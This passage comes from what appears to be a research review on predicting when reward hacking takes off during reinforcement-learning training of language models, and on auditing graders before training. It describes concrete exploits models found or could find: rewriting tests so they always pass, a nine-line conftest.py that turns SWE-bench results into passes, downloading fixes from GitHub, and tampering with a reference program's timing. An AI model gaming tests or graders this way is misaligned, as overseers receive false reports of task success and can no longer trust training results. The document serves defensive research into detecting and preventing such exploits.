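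To follow the rate itself, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Let s be a score for the trait in one output, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If T is the average trait score over the model's outputs, then

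ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive if the update made outputs with more of the trait more likely. The other term accounts for changes in the score of the same output during training, which can happen when the trait is a pattern in the model's internal activations. This term is zero for the hack rate, because whether an output is an exploit doesn't depend on which checkpoint wrote it.

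For a trait that is either present or absent, the covariance takes a simple form. Let x be the hack rate, ω₁ the average reweighting of exploits and ω₀ that of all other outputs. Then

Δx = x(1 − x)(ω₁ − ω₀).

After the update, the rate of exploits is xω₁ and the rate of everything else is (1 − x)ω₀. The odds of an exploit, x/(1 − x), have therefore been multiplied by ω₁/ω₀. If exploits keep a constant advantage over the other rollouts, and each update turns that advantage into the same reweighting, this ratio is the same at every step. The log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), then rise in a straight line by b = ln(ω₁/ω₀) per step. At a hack rate of one half the log-odds are zero, so a run that starts at rate p reaches onset after

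t = ln((1 − p)/p) / b

steps, which is close to ln(1/p)/b when p is small. With b = 0.23, a starting rate of 1% leads to onset at step 20, and halving the starting rate delays onset by only three steps. On a plot of the hack rate, such a run looks flat and then climbs abruptly, although the log-odds have been rising at the same pace throughout.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, and each prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model was right. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. The researchers measured deference on 512 separate questions as how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it. The changes in deference predicted from the covariance closely matched those measured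 directly. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion.

In a simpler test with 8,192 possible prompt-answer pairs, Soubki and colleagues could compute every term exactly. A trait that no answer showed could not become more common, however closely it was meant to be tied to reward. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so an exploit's rate is rarely exactly zero, but it can be so low that a run never samples the exploit.

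Computing ω requires the checkpoint after the update, so the Price equation alone can only account for a change that has already happened. Forecasting with it requires an assumption about how the reweighting will behave later, such as the constant b. *Value Dynamics*, a post on how a model's values shift when a judge selects among candidate answers, makes such an assumption. According to the post, the spread of the answers and the correlation between the judge's preferences and a value, both measured in the first round, predict where the value ends up.

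Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Arguments about how trait rates change are mostly qualitative today, and the framework is meant to give researchers quantities for comparing and testing them. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had made one such argument in its behavioral selection model. In that model, a pattern of thinking becomes common if the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected, and the pattern's prior likelihood also affects the outcome. In the onset formula, b corresponds to the effect of selection and p to the prior likelihood.

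### Planted words with different starting rates

A direct test needs several exploits that differ mainly in how often the untrained model produces them. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes close. Prime Intellect, a company that runs training infrastructure, asked Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters, to write a story about an ancient forest. The company rewarded stories that contained one particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.0001.

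The first three columns below are from Prime Intellect. The other two are calculated from them, using 128 stories per step.

| Word | Starting rate | Steps to reach 50% | Expected stories with the word per batch | Log-odds gained per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
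| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 | 107 | Already above 50% |

For "midnight", the log-odds at the start are ln(0.0156/0.9844), or −4.14. They reached zero in 18 steps, a gain of 0.23 per step. "Forgotten" had a starting rate five times as high and gained 0.22 per step, so the two words agree well with a constant b. Prime Intellect describes the relationship between starting rate and time of onset as log-linear above a rate of about 1%, with each doubling of the starting rate bringing onset about three to five steps earlier. However, only these two words support that description, because "whisper" was past the threshold before training began.

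The growth formula fails for the rarer words. With b at 0.23, "Tuesday" should have appeared in half of the stories by about step 28, but it had not done so by step 100. The formula predicts 25 steps for "copper" and 23 for "ocean", but they took 45 and 44. Prime Intellect describes the relationship as flattening below 1%, which fits "copper" and "ocean" but not "Tuesday". "Tuesday" started at half the rate of "copper" and took at least 55 steps longer, while the formula predicts a difference of three steps.

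Another of Prime Intellect's experiments supports the growth formula at higher rates. The model wrote short texts under explicit rules, and a hidden part of the reward went to texts containing the word "silver". In runs where hacking took off, the share of texts with "silver" rose from near zero to about half in roughly 20 steps. Growth of 0.23 per step would raise the share from 1% to 50% in the same time. The variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of the share passing one half. The growth formula implies this, since the variance of a reward that is either 0 or 1 is x(1 − x), which is largest when x is one half. The peak is of little use as a warning because it arrives with onset.

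### When most batches contain no exploit

At the starting rates of the three slow words, a batch of 128 contains less than one story with the word on average, which the growth formula doesn't account for. About 82% of batches contain no story with "Tuesday" and about 67% contain none with "copper", compared with only 13% for "midnight". A batch without the word gives the update nothing to reinforce, so the word's log-odds can't rise steadily at that stage.

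The delay comes mostly from slow early growth, not from the wait for the first example. If every word takes the same 18 steps as "midnight" to go from 1.56% to 50%, then "Tuesday" spent about 82 steps below 1.56%, "copper" 27 and "ocean" 26. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" should have first appeared within five or six steps on average. For perhaps 75 more steps, the model had already been rewarded for using it but still used it too rarely for the reward to compound.

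Huang and colleagues' rule suggests why. Only sampled rollouts update the weights, so the push toward a rare exploit should be proportional to the number of examples of it in the batch, and therefore to its rate x. If each example raises the log-odds by a fixed amount, then while x is small, 1/x falls by a constant amount per step. For "Tuesday", 1/x had to fall from 640 to 64, for "copper" from 320 to 64, and for "ocean" from 213 to 64. Dividing each fall by the estimated number of steps gives 7.0, 9.5 and 5.7 per step. These agree to within a factor of two, which is reasonable for such noisy data, but a slow constant growth rate for all three words would fit almost as well. The exact form of early growth is therefore uncertain, but it is much slower than growth above 1%.

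Lyu and colleagues found a 0.75% threshold for quick spread, which suggests a similar boundary. At their 256 rollouts per step, that is about two rewarded exploits per step, the same as for "midnight".

The starting rates of the rarest words are also very uncertain. All six rates in the table are multiples of 1/640 after rounding, so Prime Intellect probably counted each word in 640 stories, or five batches of 128. If so, "Tuesday" appeared in only one story, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. The 95% interval for one story in 640 runs from 0.004% to 0.87%, so the true rate for "Tuesday" could be higher than that for "ocean". The table also gives only one onset per word, without repeated runs to show how much onset varies between seeds.

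The words also differ in more than their starting rates. After training to include "Tuesday", the model wrote different kinds of stories, and nine other words that Prime Intellect tracked changed in frequency by more than five percentage points, including "iron", which rose by 20 points, and "seven", which rose by 12. Training on "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a copper key or copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a forest story. "Tuesday" may therefore have grown slowly partly because the model had to change the whole story to use it. A starting rate does not capture this difficulty, and real exploits probably vary in it at least as much as words do.

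### A few cheating examples in earlier training

The starting rate depends on earlier training, and a small change in that training can decide whether a run hacks at all. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses an environment based on the arithmetic game Countdown, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with a function that tests the answer, and it can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to a number it knows how to reach, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The proxy reward is based on whether the test passes, while the gold check is whether the answer solves the original problem.

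Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. Khalifa and colleagues generated about 16,000 solutions with OpenAI's o4-mini, which occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer. As is common, they kept every solution that passed the tests, including ones that cheated. About 1.2% of the remaining 15,599 examples, or roughly 190, contained cheating.

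Without this fine-tuning, two of the eight models learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and the other six improved at the actual game. With it, the models still started with a hack rate of nearly zero, but many began to exploit the tests within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked in more than 96% of answers in the final evaluation, but Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B remained near zero throughout.

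The comparison mixes two changes, since the fine-tuned models also learned from more than 15,000 honest solutions. A second experiment better isolates the effect of the cheating examples. The researchers fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, replacing honest solutions with cheating ones until these made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total. All three models started hacking later at 5% than at the higher shares. The growth model predicts this later onset if more cheating examples mean a higher starting rate. For Llama 3.2 3B, the share affected only the timing, and the hack rate always reached about 80%. For the two Qwen models, the 5% runs also levelled off at a lower hack rate.

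Khalifa and colleagues attribute these differences to the share of cheating examples alone, but because the dataset size was fixed, the number of cheating examples also rose, from 100 to 200 to 400. Comparing the two experiments gives their explanation some support. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% with about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% with 100 among 2,000. The amount of fine-tuning also differed, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

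A few hundred rollouts from each fine-tuned model would probably have contained almost no exploits, whether the model later reached a hacking rate above 96% or never hacked. Reading the fine-tuning data may be more useful. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini cheating, hacked almost entirely by overriding the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Because these are different models, fine-tuning may not be the only cause of the difference, but the cheating examples are a good place to look for the exploit that will appear.

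### Rare exploits in a run that ends

From the planted words, Prime Intellect concludes that there is no safe level of rarity, and that "Rare hacks aren't impossible, just slow." This would be plausible if a run could continue forever, but real runs have a budget. Whether a rare hack takes off before the last step depends on how it grows from rates lower than any Prime Intellect tested. Its rarest word appeared in about one story in 640, which is common compared with many exploits.

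The two growth rules give very different onset times at lower starting rates. The table applies both to Prime Intellect's setting of 128 rollouts per step. Under one rule, the log-odds rise by 0.23 per step. Under the other, 1/x falls by 7 per step until the rate reaches 1.56%, and onset comes 18 steps later. The last column gives the step by which half of the runs would have sampled at least one exploit at the starting rate.

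| Starting rate | Onset with constant growth | Onset with growth in proportion to exploits sampled | Half of runs have sampled an exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 23 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 30 | 150 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 40 | 1,400 | 54 |
| 0.001% | 50 | 14,000 | 540 |

The figures are extrapolations from a few noisy runs, but they are enough to rule out constant growth for rare exploits. At a starting rate of 0.01%, constant growth puts onset at step 40, before half of the runs would have sampled a single exploit. The proportional rule could put onset too late, because one update on a successful exploit might sharply raise the rate of similar exploits and speed up growth soon after discovery.

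Two results from other environments give a rough check. Wong and colleagues saw hacking dominate after 80 to 100 steps from a starting rate of 0.09%. Constant growth would predict about 30 steps, and the proportional rule 170. The policy that Lyu and colleagues trained without planted exploits started from a rate of about 0.011% and produced no more exploits than it would have at an unchanged rate. Constant growth at 0.23 per step would have led to onset within about 40 steps, and that run lasted 300. Both comparisons involve other models and learning rates, and the judge in the second may have rejected some types of exploit. Still, rare exploits clearly did not spread in the second run, which had a normal training budget.

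How much rarity matters also depends on the run. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, considers when training favours a model that reasons about how to get reward. In the toy model, training on more diverse tasks can offset a lower prior probability of such reasoning, and the boundary between favouring it and not favouring it is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of the two quantities. If *Physics of RL* is right, a habit rare enough to be harmless in one narrow environment could still take over in a broader run. Prime Intellect also reports that a rare exploit grows only if the ordinary reward doesn't dominate the update. In its experiments, hacking came sooner when the ordinary task was too easy or too hard for the model to improve at.

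The starting rate alone can't rank recipes that begin from the same model, because it is the same for all of them, but it can set limits for a particular run. In a 400-step run with 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a rate below about one in two million has less than a 5% chance of appearing unless training raises its rate first. An exploit with a rate above about one in 256 appears at least once per step on average, and the log-odds formula is a reasonable first guess once b is known. Between those limits, which are nearly four orders of magnitude apart, the same starting rate is compatible with onset early in the run, late in the run or not at all.

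## Testing the environment before training

The starting hack rate describes one model in one environment. If the starting policy never samples an exploit, its rate is zero, but training may still move the policy towards an exploit that the grader would accept. Whether the grader accepts a wrong answer doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, so a forecaster can search for accepted wrong answers directly, with submissions from a script, a person or a model much stronger than the one in training.

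### Listing what the grader relies on

A grader checks only part of what a model does, so an audit starts by listing what the grader checks, what it ignores and what it accepts without checking. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool in which a coding agent draws up this list for a benchmark (a set of tasks for comparing finished models). The agent finds the scoring functions, the task files and the place where the model's code runs, and marks each point where the grader relies on something the model could have changed.

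The agent then looks for eight recurring flaws. The model may share an environment with the grader, have access to the answers, or have more permissions than the task needs. The grader may run code that the model supplied, rely on test output that the model could have altered, or pass the model's text to a judge that the text can manipulate. The checks may also be weak, such as loose string matching or a test that accepts something easier than the task. Finally, the agent writes a working exploit to confirm the flaws.

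SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, has a flaw of the second kind. Its grader runs the tests in a container that holds the model's patch. It restores a known set of test files but leaves any other file the patch added. Python's test runner automatically loads a file called conftest.py, and nine lines in that file can change every result to a pass. Across ten benchmarks, BenchJack found 219 flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a task. However, BenchJack reads the grader's code, which a policy in training usually can't do, so its results show which exploits exist but are weak evidence of how readily a model would find them.

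Training environments have similar weaknesses. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) audited 147 environments while training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents. They merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories, though many repaired crashes or grading errors rather than loopholes. The most common loophole was a leaked reference answer, which 60 environments gave the model in some form, mostly through feedback, metadata or error messages. In SWE-smith, which creates repair tasks by inserting a bug into working code, one version-control command restored the original code. The list should therefore cover every channel through which information reaches the model, as well as what the grader scores.

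When a language model grades answers against a list of criteria, the criteria missing from the list matter as much as those on it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that, on medical and scientific questions, weak graders gave credit for partly met criteria and stronger graders did so less often. Even with a strong grader, the trained model's answers became more complete but less factually correct and less concise. Judges who scored the answers without the criteria preferred the untrained model.

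### Submitting answers that should fail

The simplest test needs no model. The forecaster submits an empty answer, a constant answer, random guesses and a program that does nothing, and checks that each scores about zero. Zarov and colleagues fixed 16 environments in which one of these trivial strategies earned much of the reward. In one environment, the task was to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible compilation tests passed only if compilation failed. Refusing to compile anything accounted for about 80% of each of the top three scores, which ranged from 0.71 to 0.76. The best honest driver scored 0.37. In another environment, printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended at exactly that score.

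The scoring formula can hide the same problem. One environment asked for a program that tells valid cryptographic inputs from invalid ones. Let a be the share of valid inputs that the program accepts and b the share of invalid inputs that it rejects. The reward for each group of inputs was proportional to

a × b.

A program that accepts everything has a = 1 and b = 0, so it earns nothing. A program that flips a coin has a = b = 0.5 and earns a quarter of the full reward. In a simulation, the coin-flipping program scored about 12,200, eight times as much as a partial but honest implementation. For graders like this one, the researchers use Youden's J, which is a + b − 1 and equals zero for both programs.

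Trivial strategies are especially relevant to a forecast because a model can find them by chance, without any information about the grader. They are likely to be among the first exploits a run samples.

The forecaster can also damage a correct answer and check whether the grader still accepts it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this with the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks by scaling numbers, shuffling rows, cutting files short or replacing values with blanks. Five graders accepted at least one clearly wrong output. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full reward to a table with its most important column missing. Language models told to attack these tasks broke none of the five, so the two methods find different faults.

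### Attacking the grader with a model

Hand-made submissions only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gave three frontier models the instructions for 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to pass without solving the task. The models couldn't read the grader, but they broke 323 tasks (16%). A language-model judge discarded the quarter of passing attempts that were honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 broken tasks by hand.

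An audit of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose the attackers, including at least one that is clearly stronger than the policy in training. Record the prompt and what the attackers can see.
2. Give each attacker a fixed budget per task. Zhong and colleagues allow three attempts, and later attempts see why the earlier ones failed.
3. Run every passing submission through a gold check, and discard the ones that are correct.
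4. For each broken task, record the number of attempts and what the exploit required.
5. Repair the loophole and attack again, because many tasks have more than one.

The third step changes the results considerably, because the shortest patch that passes the tests for a small bug is often the correct fix. Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The attacker saw the bug report, the failing tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix, and proposed up to three patches per task. Rajan ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same 6 to 12 inputs, and counted the patch as an exploit only if the results differed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks seemed to be broken, but for three of them the only passing patches were the correct fix. When Rajan hid the correct fix from Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, 31% of its passing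 "exploits" were that fix.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate of 22% of 1,860 tasks, compared with the 16% above. Both papers count 3,632 successful attacks, so the difference probably comes from a recount of the same attacks.

| Audit | Tasks | What the attacker had | Share broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 command-line tasks | Instructions only | 16% |
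| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 command-line tasks | Instructions only | 22% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 4 | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | Tests and part of the fix | 22.4% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 | The same 49 | Tests and part of the fix | 57.8% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 | The same 49 | Tests only | 32.0% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 4 | 16 from R2E-Gym, a training set | Tests and part of the fix | 12.5% to 25% |
| Rajan, Sonnet 5.5 | 100 from SWE-bench Pro V2 | One attempt without the tests, one with | 23% |

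On the same 49 tasks, the break rate ranges from 22.4% to 57.8% depending on the attacker and what it can see. A break rate therefore means little without the attacker's name, its budget and its access. Sonnet 5.5 broke 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs but 35 different tasks in total, so each run missed about a fifth of them. Some of these exploits may be harmless, since a patch can differ from the official fix and still be valid. Counting only inputs that the bug report describes lowers the three rates for SWE-bench Verified to 8.2%, 21.8% and 10.2%.

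Auditing an environment costs little compared with training. Sonnet 4's attack on 50 tasks cost $1.43 in model calls. At that rate, one pass over an environment with 992 tasks would cost less than $30, plus the cost of running the tests.

Testing each task several times shows whether the risk is concentrated in certain tasks. On 102 tasks that Zeng and colleagues tested three times each, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 43.5% of attempts and broke 68.6% of the tasks at least once. If every task had been equally easy to break, three attempts at 43.5% would have broken 82% of them. Some tasks therefore broke on nearly every attempt and others on almost none, and the first group is worth repairing before training starts.

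A policy might sample an exploit that consists of a single bracket sooner than one that requires several unlikely choices. KernelBench rewards fast programs for graphics processors. The reward is the speedup, which is the running time of a reference program divided by that of the submission. On one task, an attacker that could read the grader searched Python's memory for the reference program and made it waste time before each measurement, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862. Attackers with access to the grader used this pattern twice, but none of 49 attempts without access did. By the rule of three, the chance that one such attempt finds it is below about 6%. This exploit requires several unlikely choices in a row. If a policy independently made each of three such choices once in 100 rollouts, it would make all three about once in a million rollouts.

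### What a model finds when asked and when not

An attack shows which exploits a model can find when told to look for them. The policy in training usually gets no such instruction, and it can learn only from exploits it samples without one.

EleutherAI measured both conditions on its set of about 750 coding problems. Its Qwen 3 models learned slowly under reinforcement learning even when the researchers varied the number of turns, the mix of exploits and the training settings. Only prompts that asked for exploits sped up the learning. In the run that EleutherAI shows, the gap between the rewards from the flawed and secure verifiers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself.

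EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13 types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-20b each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS-20b still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen's rate fell below 5%. An audit that always told the models to look for exploits would have rated them as equally risky. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen's reluctance to exploit without being told to also explains why the Qwen models learned so slowly under reinforcement learning. However, both models had already been trained on exploits, so these tests don't show how often an ordinary starting policy would exploit without the instruction.

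A comparison on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, gave a similar result. Sonnet 5.5 broke 9 of 112 tasks (8%) when told to attack. Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models that were simply attempting the tasks, and model reviewers confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. The first percentage is a share of tasks and the second a share of patches, and some of the 12 may be honest mistakes.

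Rajan also tested whether an audit predicts how ordinary models score. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 had broken in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can only break a task if it can pass the tests, and models find such tasks easier to pass honestly too. When Rajan compared the broken tasks with random sets of tasks that the attacker could pass, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.09), but there was a modest difference when Rajan combined three attack runs (p = 0.014).

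Varying the prompt can show how much encouragement a model needs before it uses an exploit. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses five prompts. One asks the model to hack as a service to the developers, another says that only the grading script matters, and a neutral one describes known exploits without judging them. The last two forbid hacking, and one adds that only dangerously misaligned systems would do it. An exploit that appears under the neutral prompt, or despite a ban, is a stronger warning than one that appears only when the prompt encourages it. However, even the neutral prompt mentions exploits, which a training prompt normally wouldn't.

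A forecaster can plant a loophole in the environment to measure how often the model exploits it without being asked to. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) presents a framework for adding known loopholes to an existing environment so that a program can tell for certain whether the model used them. The measured rate is for the planted loophole, which may be easier or harder to find than the real ones.

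An attacker can also learn by reinforcement instead of following a prompt. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) starts the attacker from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and trains it against a frozen reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. A second network, the auditor, learns to recognise exploits from the reward model's internal activations, and the attacker loses reward when the auditor rates its answer as a likely exploit. In the policy's main training run, the auditor then reduces the reward for such answers. On coding tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the share of answers that gamed the tests from 3.8% to 56.9%, while training with the auditor raised it to 18.4%.

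Such an attacker should find exploits closer to those the policy will discover than a prompted attacker would, because it starts from the same model and follows the reward. However, it requires its own training run. It may also reveal more than the exploit it trained on, since an attacker that learned to game code also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although it was not rewarded for agreeing with users.

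### Whether the model can solve the task honestly

Two environments with the same loophole can lead to different onsets if the intended task is easier in one of them. Prime Intellect tested this in the experiments where a hidden part of the reward went to texts containing the word "silver". The prompt asked for a short text on the benefits of exercise and set nine rules, such as no commas and exactly five sentences. With w as the weight of the hidden part, the reward was

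(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score.

Prime Intellect kept the hidden part the same and changed only how the rules counted towards the visible score.

| How the rules counted | Visible score | Step at which half of the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Text must satisfy every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Text must satisfy any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
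| Average over all nine rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking came first where the model could not reach the visible goal, then where it had already met the goal, and last where it could still improve. Prime Intellect attributes this order to competition between the visible score and the hidden word for influence over the update. If every text gets the same visible score, only the hidden word distinguishes one rollout from another.

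If training normalises rewards as GRPO does, the size of this effect follows from the advantage formula. Suppose the hidden part has a weight of 0.2, one text in a group of 16 contains the word, and the word is unrelated to the visible score. If all the visible scores are identical, the text with the word has an expected advantage 4.1 higher than the others. If the visible scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference falls to about 1.0, because the word now accounts for only a small part of the variation in reward.

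The order of the five results fits this explanation, but each result comes from a single run. Prime Intellect's prompt experiments include a run with no added instruction, which seems to repeat the setting with all nine rules averaged. That run reached the threshold at step 64 instead of 58, so gaps of about six steps may be chance. The two settings in which the model could improve also differ by 19 steps, which the explanation doesn't account for.

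The finding that easy tasks speed up hacking doesn't apply to every exploit. In Prime Intellect's environment, the hidden word adds a bonus on top of the visible score. In the run_tests() environment, overwriting the tests replaces an honest solution and earns the same reward, so the exploit gains nothing on problems the model solves every time. This fits Wong and colleagues' observation that hacking came later and was rarer on easier problems. An exploit that replaces the work is therefore a risk on tasks the model can't do, while one that adds a bonus is also a risk on tasks the model always solves.

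A forecaster can measure solvability with the same rollouts used to count exploits. For each task, the gold check shows whether the starting policy always fails, always succeeds, or sometimes succeeds. Tasks that the policy always fails need a closer look, because the environment may make them impossible. Zarov and colleagues found problems with empty descriptions, as well as 982 tasks that lacked a program their grader needed. According to Rajan, OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that reject correct solutions. On such tasks, an exploit may be the only way to earn the reward.

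*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on training its models, describes checks for testing an environment before training. For coding tasks that come with a reference solution, the tests for the requested change must fail before the solution is applied and pass afterwards, with the same results in eight reruns. A coding agent also attempts each task four times, and a second agent judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. If the second agent considers a failing solution correct, this suggests that the tests are too strict.

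### Rules and warnings that speed up the exploit

Developers often respond to a known exploit by adding a rule against it. Prime Intellect banned words containing the letter "v", such as "silver", but the rule encouraged the hack. Many ordinary words contain a "v", so it lowered the visible score that the model could reach and left the hidden bonus as the main thing to gain.

Two further reasons may lie in how the reward was calculated. If the new rule was one of ten that counted equally, breaking it lowered the reward by (1 − w)/10, while the hidden word added w. Including the word therefore raised the reward whenever w was above 1/11, or about 9%. And a text that already contained "have" or "every" had broken the rule anyway, so adding "silver" brought no further penalty. A rule like this deters an exploit only if the penalty is larger than the gain and honest answers can easily avoid the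 penalty.

Prompt warnings had a similar effect. Prime Intellect told one model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and another that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. The table shows the step at which hacking began to rise rapidly.

| Added instruction | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Don't write about metals | 41 | 53 |
| None | 64 | 66 |
| May optimise for any scoring pattern | 51 | Not within 100 steps |

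Both models started hacking earlier when given the warning. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models respond to the topic more reliably than to the "don't". Permission sped up hacking in the smaller model and may have prevented it in the larger one. With one run per condition, the 13-step gap in the larger model could be chance. Still, a change to the prompt or the rules can change the starting hack rate, so the forecaster should measure that rate again after every repair.

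### What a clean audit rules out

An audit that breaks no tasks is evidence mainly about attackers like the one it used. One attacker in Rajan's study had an hour per attempt and was told to try at least three kinds of attack, and it broke none of 61 scientific tasks. By the rule of three, a similar attacker with one attempt per task would break fewer than about 5% of similar tasks. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker with greater ability, more attempts or better information.

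Zeng and colleagues tested how well a stronger attacker could exploit tasks that had been repaired against a weaker one. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, attack the 102 tasks while another copy repaired the graders, until the attacker found nothing more or the budget ran out. Claude Opus 5, a stronger model, then attacked the repaired tasks. Its success rate per attempt fell from 69.9% to 12.1% when it couldn't see the grader, but only from 99.3% to 63.1% when it could.

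A policy in training usually can't read the grader, but it makes many more attempts than an auditor does. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each makes about 52 attempts at each of 992 tasks, compared with three in a typical audit. Each reward also gives information about what the grader accepts, and the updates store it in the weights. Zarov and colleagues concluded that "The policy is the most thorough auditor", because training rollouts, not code review, first revealed many of the faults they fixed.

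Repairing an environment can also redirect a policy to an exploit that auditors had no reason to look for in the first audit. After Zarov and colleagues removed the solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, the policy downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, where the task was to write a compiler, the grader changed the names and spacing in its test programs so that memorised answers would fail. One agent built a table of answers that ignored names and spacing, and the table matched all 518 altered programs. The agent scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289.

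Before its run, Xiaomi repeatedly had an agent try to hack the training environments and repaired what it found, until the agent could no longer break any of them. The agent uncovered many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in earlier training. *MiMo-V2.6* warns that the policy may still find shortcuts this screening missed as it changes during training, and Xiaomi kept auditing rollouts throughout the run. Confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of rollouts, which could still mean up to 500 of the about 25,000 rollouts in each step. Xiaomi also set the reward of every confirmed exploit to zero, so the low rate can't show how well the screening would have prevented exploits without that correction.

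## Forecasting from cheaper runs of the same environment

An audit finds the wrong answers that a grader accepts, and sampling shows how often the untrained model produces them, but neither shows how quickly training will spread an exploit once the model has found it. A developer can measure that speed by training a much smaller model in the same environment and recording every rollout. The small run won't match the planned one, because the larger model starts with different success and hack rates, and the developer may want a different task order, learning rate or number of rollouts per task.

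Deng and colleagues built SimHack to extrapolate from small training runs to larger ones. It simulates a run without a language model, tracking only how often each task produces a correct answer, an exploit or something else.

### Why the starting rate isn't enough

Deng and colleagues write a recipe as R = (π₀, C, h), where π₀ is the starting policy, C is the curriculum (the tasks and their order), and h covers the remaining settings, such as the learning rate. They define onset, t₅₀, by the half-of-rollouts threshold and forecast a probability distribution for t₅₀ given R.

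A simpler forecast would rank starting policies by how often they already hack. Prime Intellect's results with planted words give some support for this, since rarer words generally took longer to spread. But Deng and colleagues found that, in their coding environment, a policy with a higher starting hack rate could take much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

The two findings are compatible. Prime Intellect changed only the word and kept the model, prompt and settings the same, so the rates of the two words that started between 1% and 10% grew at nearly the same speed. Policies can differ in how fast an exploit grows. Under the log-odds growth model, a policy that starts at 1% and gains 0.23 in log-odds per step reaches onset at step 20, while one that starts at 0.1% but gains 0.46 per step reaches it at step 15. A forecast therefore needs the growth speed as well as the starting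 rate, and SimHack estimates the speed from reference runs.

### One simulated step

For each task, SimHack stores the probability that a rollout is correct, that it is a hack and that it is anything else. The starting values come from sampling the starting policy, with 1,024 rollouts per task in the run_tests() environment. SimHack then expresses them as logarithms relative to the "other" category:

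z_correct = ln(p_correct / p_other) and z_hack = ln(p_hack / p_other).

Training changes two offsets per task, Δ_correct and Δ_hack, which start at zero. To compute the current probabilities, SimHack gives correct answers a weight of e^(z_correct + Δ_correct), hacks a weight of e^(z_hack + Δ_hack) and everything else a weight of 1, then divides each weight by the total.

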